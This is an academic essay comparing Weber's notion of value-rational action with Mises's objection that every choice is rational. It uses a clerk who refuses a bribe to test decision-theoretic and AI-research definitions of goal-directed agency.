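# Value-rational action and the definition of goal-directed agency

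## The question and the concepts it needs

The German sociologist Max Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, called action value-rational when people act from a conscious belief that a way of acting is worthwhile for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. The economist Ludwig von Mises objected, in *Sociology and History*, that duty is an end like any other, so acting for its sake is as rational as anything else people do. Their disagreement bears on what it takes for someone, or something, to pursue a goal, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists still argue about.

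A small case illustrates the difficulty. Someone offers a clerk 1,000 to sign a statement she knows is false. If she refuses, a colleague will sign it within the hour, so the statement will go into the file either way. She knows this but still refuses, because signing would be dishonest.

An hour later, the file contains the same false statement it would have contained had the clerk signed, and it will mislead the same people. The clerk is 1,000 poorer than she could have been, and whoever offered the money still has it. The page also carries a different name, which will matter later in the argument. But nobody who reads the file cares whose name it is, and nobody will thank the clerk or think better of her.

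She thought about the offer and can give her reason for refusing it. She also refused a similar offer last month and expects to refuse the next one, so the refusal can't be dismissed as a slip, a reflex or a misunderstanding. Nor can it be dismissed as doing nothing, because Weber counted deliberately refraining from something as action if the person attaches a meaning to it, as she plainly does.

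Yet we usually explain a deliberate act by naming something the person expects it to bring about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same idea, that an agent chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it finds desirable, as a firm sets a price to make a profit. But the only effect the clerk expects her refusal to have on her own affairs is the loss of the money, which counts against refusing. Perhaps she is not pursuing a goal, or a goal need not be a result, or the comparison of the two offices may have left out what she cares about.

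People also face such choices outside philosophy. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments on what they call the replacement excuse, the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will". For example, a trader who passes up a profitable but unethical deal may simply hand it to a competitor. They conclude only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits how far the excuse affects behaviour. This gives some reason to think that real people act like the clerk, but it leaves open what those who resist the excuse are aiming at, if anything.

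### Acts, outcomes, ends and means

An act is something a person can choose to do or not do. The clerk has two, signing and refusing. An outcome is what the world is like after an act, described without mentioning the act. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of choice on this separation of acts from outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a "state" (a feature of the world that the person cannot control), and each cell holds an outcome. For the clerk, the relevant state is whether the colleague is at work.

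| | Colleague is at work | Colleague is off sick |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk signs | Statement in the file, clerk has the 1,000 | Statement in the file, clerk has the 1,000 |
| Clerk refuses | Statement in the file, clerk has no 1,000 | No statement in the file, clerk has no 1,000 |

As the case is described, the clerk is certain that the left-hand column applies. Its two cells differ only by 1,000, so anyone who cares only about what the cells contain, and would rather have the money, should sign.

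More detailed cells would make sense of the clerk's refusal, but they would also include her act in the description of its own result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theory works only if the outcomes are specific in every respect that matters to the person. Someone who likes lemonade only in hot weather needs "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" as separate outcomes. By the same reasoning, the clerk needs a cell that reads "statement in the file, no 1,000, and I did not sign it". Because that cell includes her refusal to sign, the table no longer shows a person choosing an act for what comes after it.

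There is also a technical problem. Savage assumed that people have preferences over every possible act, where an act is any way of pairing states with outcomes. If "my colleague signed what I refused to sign" is an outcome, some imaginary act must produce it even in the state where the colleague is at home in bed. It is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about that act.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by dropping the separation. In his theory, people attach value to propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the person can make true. The clerk can then rank "I sign a false statement" low, just like "it rains all weekend", without anyone redescribing the results. So two standard theories of choice differ over whether a person can directly value the kind of thing the clerk objects to.

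An end is what someone acts for, and a means is what she does or uses to attain it. A clerk who takes the bribe to pay her rent has paying the rent as her end and the signature as her means. The refusing clerk's end is less obvious. If it is to keep the false statement out of the file, refusing is a hopeless means, and she knows it. If it is to spare herself an evening of guilt, she has an ordinary end, a future feeling, and refusing is a sensible means to it. One could test this second possibility by offering her a pill that removes the guilt. If she still refuses the bribe, avoiding guilt was not her end.

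The remaining candidate is that she herself should not sign. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn expressed this attitude in a line quoted by the Solzhenitsyn Center in *The Atlantic reprints the Nobel Lecture*: the lie may come into the world and may even triumph, "But not through me." If this is the clerk's end, refusing is itself what she wants, rather than a means to it as wages are a means to paying rent. Much of the disagreement between Weber and Mises was about whether something so close to the act should be called an "end".

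### Preferences, utility and policies

A preference ordering ranks options from most to least preferred, with ties allowed. Suppose the clerk can refuse, sign for 1,000, or sign for nothing, and prefers them in that order. Her ranking is complete because she can compare any two options. It is transitive because she ranks refusing above signing for 1,000, signing for 1,000 above signing for nothing, and also refusing above signing for nothing.

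Transitivity is the condition that substantially restricts preferences. A muddled clerk might agree with the first two of these comparisons but prefer signing for nothing to refusing. If she starts by refusing, she will pay a small fee to switch to signing for nothing, then switch to signing for 1,000, and then switch back to refusing. She is back where she began, minus the fee, and a swindler can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Her loss differs from the honest clerk's because she ends up worse off by her own standards, whereas the honest clerk gives up 1,000 once, for something she ranks higher.

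A utility function assigns numbers to options or outcomes, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. The honest clerk's preferences can be represented by 3 for refusing, 2 for signing for 1,000 and 1 for signing for nothing. The numbers 500, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because only the order counts at this stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. Having a utility function is therefore a very weak requirement. A second clerk might refuse because she loathes the man offering the money. If she ranks the three options in the same order, the same numbers fit her, so we can't use them to tell which clerk is acting from honesty and which from hatred.

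Measuring how much more someone prefers one thing to another requires richer evidence, which theorists usually get by asking about gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she values a sure holiday in Bangkok as much as a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It is much less clear that a duty not to lie has a place on such a scale.

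Economists and philosophers also tend to disagree about what a preference is. Many economists take "the clerk prefers refusing" to report only how she chooses or would choose. Most philosophers take her preference to be a judgement that refusing is the more choiceworthy option, and they use that judgement to explain her choice. On the first reading, "she did what she preferred" is nearly a tautology, but on the second it could be false, because she might judge that signing was the better option all things considered and still be unable to bring herself to sign.

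A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it can observe. The clerk's policy might be to sign what she believes true and refuse what she believes false, whoever is asking and whatever they pay. Or it might be to refuse any bribe below 5,000. Both policies produce the same refusal today, but they differ when someone offers 6,000. An observer can therefore learn rather little about the clerk's aims from a single act, however well described, so the more demanding definitions of agency are based on policies instead.

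### Three senses of "goal-directed"

Researchers who try to define agency formally do not share a vocabulary. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that authors use "coherence", "agency" and "goal-directedness" in different ways for closely related ideas. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations before adding their own. Three senses cover most of what matters for the clerk.

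In the choice sense, an agent is goal-directed if it picks the option it ranks highest, whatever the ranking is about. This is the ordinary notion in economics and decision theory. The clerk counts as goal-directed if her ranking is consistent and puts refusing at the top. She does not count if her rankings are circular or if she refuses despite ranking signing higher.

In the outcome sense, a goal-directed agent is one that would act differently if its acts had different effects and it knew about the difference. Kenton and colleagues defend a definition of this type and contrast a firm with a rock. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The clerk is goal-directed in this sense if some change in the effects would make her sign,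 for instance if her signature would save a life, but not if she would refuse whatever the consequences for herself or anyone else.

This test is harder to apply to her than to the firm. She would sign if the statement were true, but that difference could be understood as a change in the effects of signing or in what kind of act signing is. She counts as responsive to effects only on the first view. The table of acts and outcomes raised the same problem, and a definition phrased in terms of effects has it too.

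In the predictive sense, an agent is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour better by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it has none. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure is roughly how much better an observer predicts the system's decisions by supposing that it is optimising something, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. The clerk is goal-directed in this sense if an observer predicts her behaviour better by assuming that she aims to keep her name off falsehoods than by assuming that she has no aim.

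Suppose that twenty statements cross the clerk's desk, and she signs the true ones and refuses the false ones. An observer who thinks she is tossing a coin gives that record a chance of about one in a million. An observer who credits her with the aim of signing only true statements expects exactly what happened. How much better the second observer does depends on the goal chosen and on the alternative explanation it is compared with. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions cannot affect. If the observer supposes that the clerk wants to keep false statements out of the file, but a colleague always stands ready to sign them, her score for that goal is zero however often she refuses. And a third observer, who says only that she follows a rule against signing falsehoods and never mentions a goal, predicts the twenty decisions just as well as the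 second.

The three senses can conflict even for things much simpler than clerks. An ordinary thermostat would not change its behaviour if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues deny that the thermostat, considered separately from its designers, is an agent. Yet treating it as trying to keep the room warm predicts its behaviour quite well, at least until someone rewires the heater.

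### Ends, rationality and useful models

Much of the confusion about the clerk comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether she has an end, whether she is rational, and whether it is useful to model her as having a goal.

Mises moved from the first to the second in a single sentence. He argued that duty and honour are ends and that action directed at them must "therefore" count as rational. This inference needs the further premise that acting for an end is enough to be rational. Mises accepted that premise, but many people would not. Suppose a clerk refuses to sign the statement in order to keep it out of the file, while knowing that her colleague will sign it. Her end is admirable, but she knows that her means is useless. In the everyday sense of the word, she is being irrational even though she is acting for an end.

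"Rational" can mean having consistent preferences or preferring the means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the relation between the two as a puzzle. The standard theorems seem to show that they are equivalent, but there are many ways of being consistent, and perhaps not all of them involve preferring the means to one's ends. The honest clerk is a plausible exception, because her preferences are consistent but it is unclear that refusing is a means to anything.

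Whether a model of an agent is useful is also a separate question from what ends the agent has. *Decision Theory*, an Encyclopedia.com entry, stresses that expected utility theory is not a claim about how people deliberate, since rational decision makers "merely act as if" they were maximising utility and need not have the concept. An economist can therefore write down a utility function for the clerk, with a large penalty for signing falsehoods, and predict her choices from it for years. The model's success would not establish that she refuses in order to avoid a penalty, just as the thermostat's predictability does not establish that it wants the room warm. Conversely, a person may have a definite end but pursue it so erratically that no simple model of her is useful.

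## Weber's four types of action, 1913 to 1920

Weber set out his four types in a few dense pages near the start of *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920. He told readers there that he had simplified, and so considerably changed, the terminology of his 1913 essay on the basic categories of sociology, published in the journal *Logos*. Adair-Toteff (2020), in *Max Weber's Economic Sociology*, considered the book probably the most difficult of Weber's works to translate, and some of the difficulties concern words central to the dispute with Mises.

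### The four definitions

Weber classified actions by what guides the person. An action is instrumentally rational when she forms expectations about how things and other people will behave, and uses these expectations as conditions or means for ends of her own that she has weighed. It is value-rational when she is guided by a belief, whether ethical, aesthetic, religious or of some other kind, that a way of behaving has unconditional worth. It is affectual when it comes from her feelings at the moment, and traditional when it comes from ingrained habit.

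A clerk of any of Weber's four types could refuse the same bribe. One expects the auditors to catch the falsehood and a trial to cost her far more than 1,000. Another is so insulted by the offer that she throws the money back before reading the statement. A third has spent thirty years returning every paper that lacks the proper stamp, and she returns this one without thinking about it. Only the fourth, the honest clerk, is value-rational, because she refuses in the belief that signing would be dishonest.

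In Weber's fuller description, an instrumentally rational person weighs the means against the ends, the ends against the side effects, and the possible ends against one another, so skill in choosing means is not enough. A clerk who carefully picks the safest way to commit a fraud, but never asks whether the fraud is worth the risk to her family, does not fully meet this description.

*Max Weber's Types of Rationality* (Kalberg, 1980) shows that Weber treated all four types as capacities that people have had in every period, rather than assigning instrumental rationality to business and value-rationality to religion. Someone who sacrifices an animal to obtain a favour from a god is acting instrumentally, and her reasoning has the same form as that of a merchant looking for the cheapest route to a profit. When Weber later listed the reasons why people accept a social order as binding, he likewise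 separated those who believe in its absolute validity from those who think their salvation depends on obeying it.

### Acting on a demand

Weber's examples of value-rational action are of people doing what they think duty, honour, beauty, a religious call, personal loyalty or the importance of some "cause" requires of them. He confined the term to action guided by commands or demands that the person believes she is under. Someone who tells the truth merely because she enjoys it doesn't qualify, and acting for the sake of beauty qualifies only where beauty seems to require something. A mason who finishes the back of a statue that will stand against a wall, because he thinks it would be wrong to leave it rough, is acting value-rationally, but a tourist who climbs a hill for the view is not.

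The demand need not be a good one, because Weber wanted sociology to study the meaning people attach to their acts and left it to ethics and other disciplines to ask whether that meaning is correct. So an inquisitor who believes God requires him to burn heretics belongs to the same type as the clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) connects Weber's idea of an "ultimate value" with Kant, who held that moral action is principled, self-disciplined and obedient to a universal law of reason. Weber kept much of this picture of the dutiful person but no longer believed reason could supply one law for everybody.

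In *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, the German original, Weber wrote that the people in these examples act without regard to the foreseeable consequences. The standard English version, the 1947 edition that the American sociologist Talcott Parsons edited and co-translated, misleadingly replaces this with a much narrower condition, that they act "regardless of possible cost to themselves". A soldier who holds a bridge so that his company can escape fits the English phrase, because he disregards the cost to himself, but he doesn't fit the German one, because he acts for the sake of a consequence. The clerk fits both, because she foresees the loss of the 1,000 and the fate of the file but lets neither decide the matter.

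"Cause" is the awkward item in the list because people who serve a cause usually want it to win, and winning is a result. Weber's definition covers them only to the extent that they believe they must serve it whether or not it wins. The social theorist Jon Elster, in his chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (Turner, 2000), noted a similar ambiguity between commands that people can obey immediately, such as not killing, and duties such as revenge, which may require planning and favourable circumstances.

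### How it differs from emotion

Weber thought that the point of both value-rational and emotional action is to do that particular kind of thing, rather than to achieve a further result. A man who hits someone in a rage may want nothing beyond the hitting, much as the clerk wants nothing beyond not signing. If having no further result in view were enough to make an action value-rational, the man's blow would be value-rational too.

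Value-rational and affectual action differ in how much conscious work lies behind the act. According to Weber, the value-rational person has clearly formulated the ultimate values that govern her action, and she plans her conduct consistently around them. His examples of affectual action are satisfying an impulse to revenge, sensual pleasure, devotion or contemplative bliss, and working off emotional tension. In the German, Weber attached the adjective *aktuell* ("present" or "of the moment") to each of the five. A wish for revenge right now may be gone by the evening, whereas the clerk's conviction also applied to the bribe she was offered last month and will apply to the next one. She may even organise her life around it, living on less than her salary so that no bribe becomes hard to refuse.

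Weber allowed for blurred borders between the types. An uncontrolled reaction to an exceptional stimulus may hardly count as meaningful action, but a person who consciously releases her feelings is usually moving towards value-rational action, instrumental action or both. Habitual action can also shift. If someone challenges the clerk who returns unstamped papers, and she comes to defend the practice as the only honest way to run an office, her traditional action has moved towards the value-rational type.

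### Irrational from one standpoint

Weber wrote that value-rational action is always irrational from the standpoint of instrumental rationality, and that it becomes more so the more the person treats her value as absolute. His reason was that the more unconditionally she cares about the worth of the act itself, the less its consequences influence her.

The claim is one of degree, as three clerks illustrate. The first refuses only bribes below 5,000. She treats honesty as one end among several, and an instrumentally minded observer can easily follow her reasoning. The second would refuse any sum but would sign to save a life, so the observer can still find a non-financial consequence that moves her. The third would not sign even to save a life, which leaves the observer with no consequence to weigh against her honesty. Weber's requirement of an unconditional demand fits the third clerk best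 and the first hardly at all.

The strictest clerk is "irrational" here only in the sense that she does not weigh ends against side effects and against each other, as the instrumental type requires. She may still be lucid, consistent and well informed. Weber also thought that conduct can become more rational in more than one way. People may replace unthinking custom with the calculation of their interests, or they may work out their ultimate values more consciously. He called complete instrumental rationality essentially a limiting case, constructed for analysis, and did not treat it as the normal human condition.

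### Values that choose ends, and wants ranked by urgency

Weber allowed the two rational types to combine. A person may choose between conflicting ends according to a value she considers binding, and then calculate how to achieve the end she has chosen. Such action is instrumentally rational only in its means. Suppose the clerk could either win a promotion or expose whoever is falsifying the files. If she believes she must expose him, her goal is settled, but she still has to decide what evidence to copy, whom to tell and when.

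Alternatively, a person may choose between conflicting wants without considering commands or demands. She takes the wants as given, consciously ranks them by urgency, and satisfies as many as she can in that order. Weber identified this procedure with the principle of marginal utility. Marginal utility is the worth of one more unit of a good, which depends on which wants the person has already met. If the clerk's salary already covers rent and food, an additional 1,000 is worth whatever she would do with it next, perhaps mend the roof. The same 1,000 would be worth more to her if her salary did not cover the rent.

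The clerk could put honesty on such a list, rank "keep my name off falsehoods" above "mend the roof", and refuse the bribe for that reason. But she would then be treating honesty as a want with a certain urgency, and in a wet winter mending the roof might become more urgent. An unconditional demand has no urgency to compare. If she permanently ranked honesty above every other want she could ever have, she would make the same choices as she would under the demand. Mises later described all action in roughly this way, as the satisfaction of wants in order of importance. Weber treated it as one thing that a person "may" do, and his definition excluded any orientation to commands.

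### Whether value-rational action has an end

The translations affect this question more than any other. Elster quotes the definitions from the 1968 edition by Guenther Roth and Claus Wittich, which can be compared with Parsons's version and a literal translation of the German.

| | German, rendered literally | Parsons (1947) | Roth and Wittich (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes action value-rational | "through conscious belief" in the unconditional worth of a way of behaving | "rational orientation to an absolute value" | "determined by a conscious belief in the value for its own sake" |
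| What the person disregards | the *Erfolg* (result or success) | "any prospects of external success" | "its prospects of success" |
| The ends of instrumental action | her own ends, sought "as *Erfolg*" and weighed | "the actor's own rationally chosen ends" | "the actor's own rationally pursued and calculated ends" |

Parsons's translation, "orientation to an absolute value", suggests that the person aims at a target. Roth and Wittich's "determined by a conscious belief" is closer to the German, in which a belief guides the action and Weber mentions no target.

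In both English versions, the person disregards her prospects of "success". Someone can succeed only at something she is trying to achieve, so a reader may conclude that she has an end and merely doesn't mind failing. *Erfolg* can also mean a result, good or bad, and translating the phrase as "independently of the result" would avoid this suggestion. Both editions translate *Erfolg* as "result" where Weber compares value-rational with emotional action, which is a fair reason to read it the same way in the definition.

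Both English definitions also lose part of Weber's German wording. He describes the ends of instrumental action as ends that the person seeks *as Erfolg*, as a result to be brought about, and he uses the same word when he says that the value-rational actor acts independently of the result. On this reading, Weber was distinguishing two things a person can act for, a result of her act and the worth of acting in that way, so value-rational action is also done for something.

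Weber did reserve the ordinary German word for an end, *Zweck*, for the instrumental type, as the name *zweckrational* shows. Where the English editions say that the value-rational person formulates her "ultimate values", he wrote of her ultimate *Richtpunkte*, the points from which she takes her bearings, as a sailor can from a star without trying to reach it. But he wasn't strict about the vocabulary. Earlier in the same chapter, in Parsons's translation, he mentions "ultimate ends or values" towards which people may orient their action. Someone who calls the clerk's duty an "end" therefore departs from the terms of the typology, but not from everything Weber wrote. She contradicts him in substance only if she also treats the duty as a result that the clerk is trying to produce.

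### Pure types and mixed motives

Weber thought that action guided in only one of the four ways, like the clerk's, was very rare, and that value-rational demands usually account for a rather modest fraction of what people do. He called the four types "ideal types", meaning that they are pure, not admirable. The sociologist makes them deliberately one-sided and then sees how closely real conduct approaches them. Weber compared this to calculating a physical reaction assuming an absolute vacuum.

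Weber illustrated the method with the Austro-Prussian War of 1866. To explain the campaign, a historian first works out what the opposing commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would have done with full knowledge of their own situation and the enemy's. She then compares this with what they did, and looks for the cause of each departure in misinformation, strategic error, logical mistakes, temperament or considerations outside strategy. An average would not serve the same purpose, because only actions that differ in degree can be averaged, and according to Weber the motives that matter in history mostly differ in kind, as fear and duty do.

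A sociologist who starts from a clerk who cares only about money will predict that she signs, with the uncomfortable result that her honesty counts as a disturbance, alongside error and bad temper. Weber defended the rational starting point as a convenience that implied nothing about how rational people really are. He also allowed other starting points, such as a pure type of mystic who is indifferent to worldly things. A sociologist could therefore start with a perfectly dutiful clerk and treat self-interest as the disturbance. Elster points out a different weakness in the method, which is that two errors can cancel each other, so a person can do exactly what the rational model predicts without having reasoned well.

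Weber's own example is a civil servant who comes to his office at the same hour every day, partly from custom and partly because disobedience would have unpleasant consequences for him. Usually, Weber thought, he also comes because staying away would offend his sense of duty, which is "to a greater or lesser extent" an absolute value to him. Motives can also conflict within a single act. A man who fights a duel follows the code of honour, but if he keeps the duel secret, he also takes account of the criminal law.

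An observer cannot easily separate these mixed motives. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, stocking his own shed, enjoying the exercise or working off a rage. Asking him helps only up to a point, since Weber thought that even honest self-analysis may miss a person's real motives. The best remedy is to compare many cases that differ only in the motive in question. Where no such cases exist, the sociologist may have to imagine one motive removed and work out what the person would then do. Weber called this procedure dangerous and uncertain. The pill that would remove the clerk's guilt is an experiment of this kind and calls for the same caution.

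As the case describes her, though, the clerk is almost purely value-rational. If she also feared the auditors, Weber could keep the label, but he would say that her action combined two types and would want to know how much each contributed.

### Conviction and responsibility

In his 1919 Munich lecture "Politics as a Vocation", Weber drew a similar contrast in moral and political terms, between an ethic of conviction (*Gesinnungsethik*) and an ethic of responsibility (*Verantwortungsethik*). The follower of the ethic of conviction does what is right and, in Weber's religious example, leaves the outcome to God. If an act done from pure conviction turns out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God's will. The follower of the ethic of responsibility holds that he must answer for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that arise from other people's ordinary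 failings.

One of Weber's cases concerned the duty to tell the truth. After the First World War, some Germans argued that this duty required their country to publish the documents that showed its guilt, whatever the consequences. Weber replied that one-sided publication would inflame passions and obscure the truth, which only an impartial inquiry into all sides could establish. He said that an absolute ethic takes no account of consequences.

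English readers can easily miss how close this is to the typology. Weber's list of what a person may value absolutely begins with *reine Gesinnung*, pure conviction, which Parsons translated as "pure sentiment". Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills, who translated the lecture in 1946, called the *Gesinnungsethik* an "ethic of ultimate ends". They used "ends" for the outlook that disregards results, while Parsons used it to define the instrumental type.

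The two contrasts do not match exactly, however. Weber's responsible politician does more than calculate, because he serves a cause he believes in and considers himself obliged to answer for the results. He is closer to the person who chooses her ends according to her values and then calculates the means.

Both ethics allow the clerk to refuse. Her refusal harms only herself, so a person who takes responsibility for consequences can accept it, though he will probably think that she ought to do something about the file. The two ethics would conflict if the colleague were otherwise going to sign a worse statement, one that would send an innocent man to prison, and the clerk could prevent this by signing the milder falsehood herself. Under a pure ethic of conviction she would still refuse, and the man's imprisonment would be the colleague's doing. Under an ethic of responsibility she would have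 to count the imprisonment among the foreseeable results of her refusal, which is a strong reason to sign. Weber did not think that this reason always settles the matter. Near the end of the lecture he said that the two ethics complement each other, and he spoke with admiration of the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and yet at some point says, with Luther, that he can do no other.

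## Mises's objection that every choice is rational, 1929 to 1949

Mises published *Sociology and History* in 1929, nine years after Weber's death. He admired much of Weber's writing on historical explanation but thought Weber had misunderstood economics. Weber regarded economic theory as an ideal type of purely rational action, and he thought that only experience could show how closely real people came to it. Mises wanted laws that hold for everyone who acts, so he had to show that they also apply to people who act from duty, anger or tradition.

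Weber's and Mises's views of Gresham's law illustrate their disagreement. According to this law, debtors who may legally pay in either of two kinds of money will pay in the kind worth less on the market. Weber considered it a prediction about purely rational people that experience had very widely confirmed. Mises replied that it holds without exception wherever its conditions are met. A debtor who pays in the more valuable money as a present to his creditor, or out of fear of him, does not meet the conditions, but he is still choosing a means to an end.

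Mises also told a story about Austrian businessmen who visited a Moscow department store, where one of them received a gold coin in his change. The cashier said he treated gold like any other money. The visitor was suspicious and eventually learned that an official had delivered the coin an hour earlier, with orders to give it to one of the foreigners. The Soviet government wanted long-term credit from the Austrians and was willing to lose the premium on a gold coin to get it. The conduct seemed to violate an economic law but was a calculated means to an end, and Mises thought other supposedly non-rational conduct would turn out the same way.

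### The argument in five steps

Mises did not number his steps, but his argument runs as follows.

1. Action is choice under scarcity. People cannot pursue one aim without giving up something they could have had instead. Even if all goods were free, they would still have to economise on their own effort and their limited lifetimes.
2. An observer can learn what someone wants only from what she does. Anything she says about her wants is merely a comment on her past or future behaviour.
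3. Reason applies to means. The results that people ultimately seek are values, and reason cannot show that these values are right or wrong.
4. A person can value a way of behaving as well as a result, and she gives it a place in the same ranking as everything else she values.
5. Someone who puts duty first is therefore pursuing an end, though not the end most people pursue, and her action is rational.

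For the clerk, this means she could have either the 1,000 or a record of never having signed a falsehood, and she chose the record. We infer from her refusal that she wanted the record more. Nobody can prove her wrong to want it, and refusing was a good way to get it.

In the third step, Mises borrowed Weber's words and said that rational action is "'rational' only in its means". Weber had used them only for the mixed case, in which a binding value has already settled the end, whereas his fully instrumental type weighs ends as well as means. Like Mises, Weber thought that reason cannot prove an ultimate value correct, but he also thought that people can be more or less willing to weigh their values against other things. Mises's version of the phrase leaves out this difference, which is the main one between the clerk and a trader.

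### What Mises's examples show

Mises's first examples are of what Weber called value-rational action. A Junker, a Prussian landed nobleman, prefers a government career to practising law because he wants to earn a living in a way that suits his social standing. Another man gives up the advantages of the civil service because he does not want to renounce his political convictions. Mises used both to show that people rank respectability and conviction alongside income. The Junker is the easier case for Mises, because a respected position is a result that the Junker can enjoy for the rest of his career. The second man is more like the clerk, since he may gain nothing except keeping his convictions.

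Mises's example of traditional action was a farmer who rejects a chemist's advice to use artificial fertiliser. The farmer says that he won't let a city man interfere, and that his father and grandfather always did well with the village's usual method. Mises concluded that the farmer considers the old method better. That is a fair account of this farmer, who defends the method by its results. But Weber held that people who defend a habit are already moving away from the traditional type, so Mises's example hardly applies to unreflective habit.

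In another case, an aristocratic landowner's steward suggests putting the family's name, title and coat of arms on the butter they sell in shops, and the landowner refuses because aristocrats do not do such things. Mises interpreted this as a decision to forgo extra income that would require him to give up part of his dignity. This sounds like a trade-off, but Mises did not say whether a large enough increase in income would have changed the landowner's mind.

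Mises's example of emotional action is a man who risks his life to save someone from drowning. The rescuer may be yielding to an impulse, feel a duty to prove himself a hero, or want a reward. In each case, according to Mises, he momentarily values the rescue above his own life and his family's future. He may judge differently the next day, but Mises thought only the rescuer's ranking at that moment mattered.

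Mises's soap example comes from a later passage about prices. Someone who only wants soap compares several shops and buys the cheapest. If he finds this tiresome, he pays a few cents more at the nearest shop. If he wants to help a poor disabled veteran, he buys from the veteran's tray at a still higher price. Mises said that an accurate household account book would list the soap at its usual price and the extra amount as "for my convenience" or "for charity". He wanted to show that the laws of exchange do not assume that buyers care only about paying as little as possible.

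The clerk could similarly enter 1,000 "for honesty", but the figure would mean something different. The veteran's customer will presumably go elsewhere if the price rises far enough, so his overpayment bears some relation to how much he cares about charity. If the clerk would have refused any sum, 1,000 is only what the other man happened to offer. It is a lower limit on the value she places on honesty, which may have no upper limit.

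### "Rational" or "instrumentally rational"

Mises's conclusion is puzzling in English, because Weber had already called the dutiful person rational when he used the term *wertrational* ("value-rational"). George Reisman's translation obscures this by calling the type "valuational", so Mises appears to be defending dutiful people against a charge of irrationality.

Uebel (2019), in *Rationality and Pseudo-Rationality in Political Economy*, points out that the English text also weakens Mises's conclusion. The English says that everything we can regard as human action "is rational", but the German has "instrumentally rational". Mises was therefore claiming that all action belongs to the first of Weber's four types. The change does not seem to have come from Mises (1960), who said in the preface to *Epistemological Problems of Economics* that he had made no suggestions about the translation.

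The stronger claim is also much harder to defend. Mises could show that the clerk is rational in some sense just by pointing out that she thinks clearly and acts on what she values, which Weber accepted. To show that she is instrumentally rational in Weber's sense, he had to show that she treats doing her duty as a result she seeks and weighs against other results, but the fourth step is only that she gives her duty a place in her ranking.

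### Material and monetary ends

Mises accused Weber of repeating an old misunderstanding of utilitarianism by counting only material values, those people can express in money, as ends. According to Mises, Weber put honour and beauty in a separate category because nobody can buy them.

Weber's text does not support the accusation. The definition of instrumental action that Mises himself quoted refers to ends that the person has considered and seeks, and it does not restrict what those ends may be. Weber's own examples of people pursuing results include some with non-monetary ends, such as generals trying to win a war and worshippers seeking a god's favour or their own salvation. The closest Mises came to evidence was Weber's discussion of Gresham's law, where, he wrote, Weber "apparently" used "rational" to mean seeking the greatest monetary gain. But people's reasons for paying in less valuable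 money usually are monetary, so the example shows little about rational action in general.

Weber's distinction concerned how a person pursues something. Two men might each fight a duel over honour, with no thought of money. The first wants his friends to admire him, which is an immaterial end, but he is acting instrumentally if he has weighed the risk of death against the admiration he expects. The second is acting value-rationally, because he fights since honour demands it and would do so even if everyone were going to despise him for it.

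Mises's argument misses Weber, but it works well against the cruder and common view that people are irrational if they sacrifice wealth, health or life for their religion, their convictions or their nation's freedom. In *Human Action*, the treatise he published in English in 1949, Mises replied to this view that wanting food and shelter is no more rational than wanting to serve such causes, and that ascetics show that people choose whether to seek comfort. He added that some people are as troubled by other people's misfortunes as by their own. He was right that ends need not be material or selfish, and that the clerk has made no error of reasoning merely by giving up something tangible for something intangible.

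### Ranking a way of acting and aiming at a result

Mises thought it more accurate to say that Weber's dutiful people value duty so highly that they set aside their other goals for it. This describes how highly they rank duty. He then concluded that duty is an end and that dutiful people direct their action at its "realization", which suggests that they are trying to bring something about. That conclusion does not follow from the ranking without a further argument, and he did not give one.

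Suppose the clerk's employer offers to hire an auditor who will prevent the other clerks from signing dozens of false statements, if she signs one herself. A clerk whose end is to have as little false signing as possible ought to accept. A clerk who thinks that she must not sign falsehoods will refuse, even though she knows that more of them will end up in the files. We could say that both clerks put honesty first, but only the first is trying to bring it about as a result. Weber's definition of value-rational action describes the second.

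In *Human Action*, Mises explained more fully what an end is, and named three conditions for action. The person must feel some uneasiness, be able to imagine a state of affairs that would suit her better, and expect that her behaviour can remove or reduce the uneasiness. The end of her action is to bring about that better state. Mises also counted omissions as actions, so he would have agreed with Weber that the clerk acts when she declines to sign.

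The better state is harder to identify. It can only be the one in which she has not signed, since it is not a file without the false statement or, if she would refuse the bribe even after taking the pill, an evening without guilt. She can bring this state about by not signing, but calling it a "state of affairs" only redescribes the refusal. If Mises accepts that description, he can say that she acts for an end, but he has not found the sort of result that Weber said she disregards.

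Mises probably would have accepted it. He insisted that "happiness" and "satisfaction" were purely formal terms in his theory, covering whatever a person wants, and he called the proposition that people seek only happiness "tautological". But because these terms cover anything a person could want, applying them to all her wants does not show that those wants are alike.

### "Whatever the consequences"

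Mises's restatement also leaves out part of what Weber meant by acting without regard to consequences. "She values honesty more than 1,000" ranks two options that the clerk has now, while "she would refuse whatever the consequences" describes what she would do in a great many situations that have not arisen. The three clerks differ in how absolute their honesty is, but they all refuse today's bribe, so their choices give Mises the same evidence.

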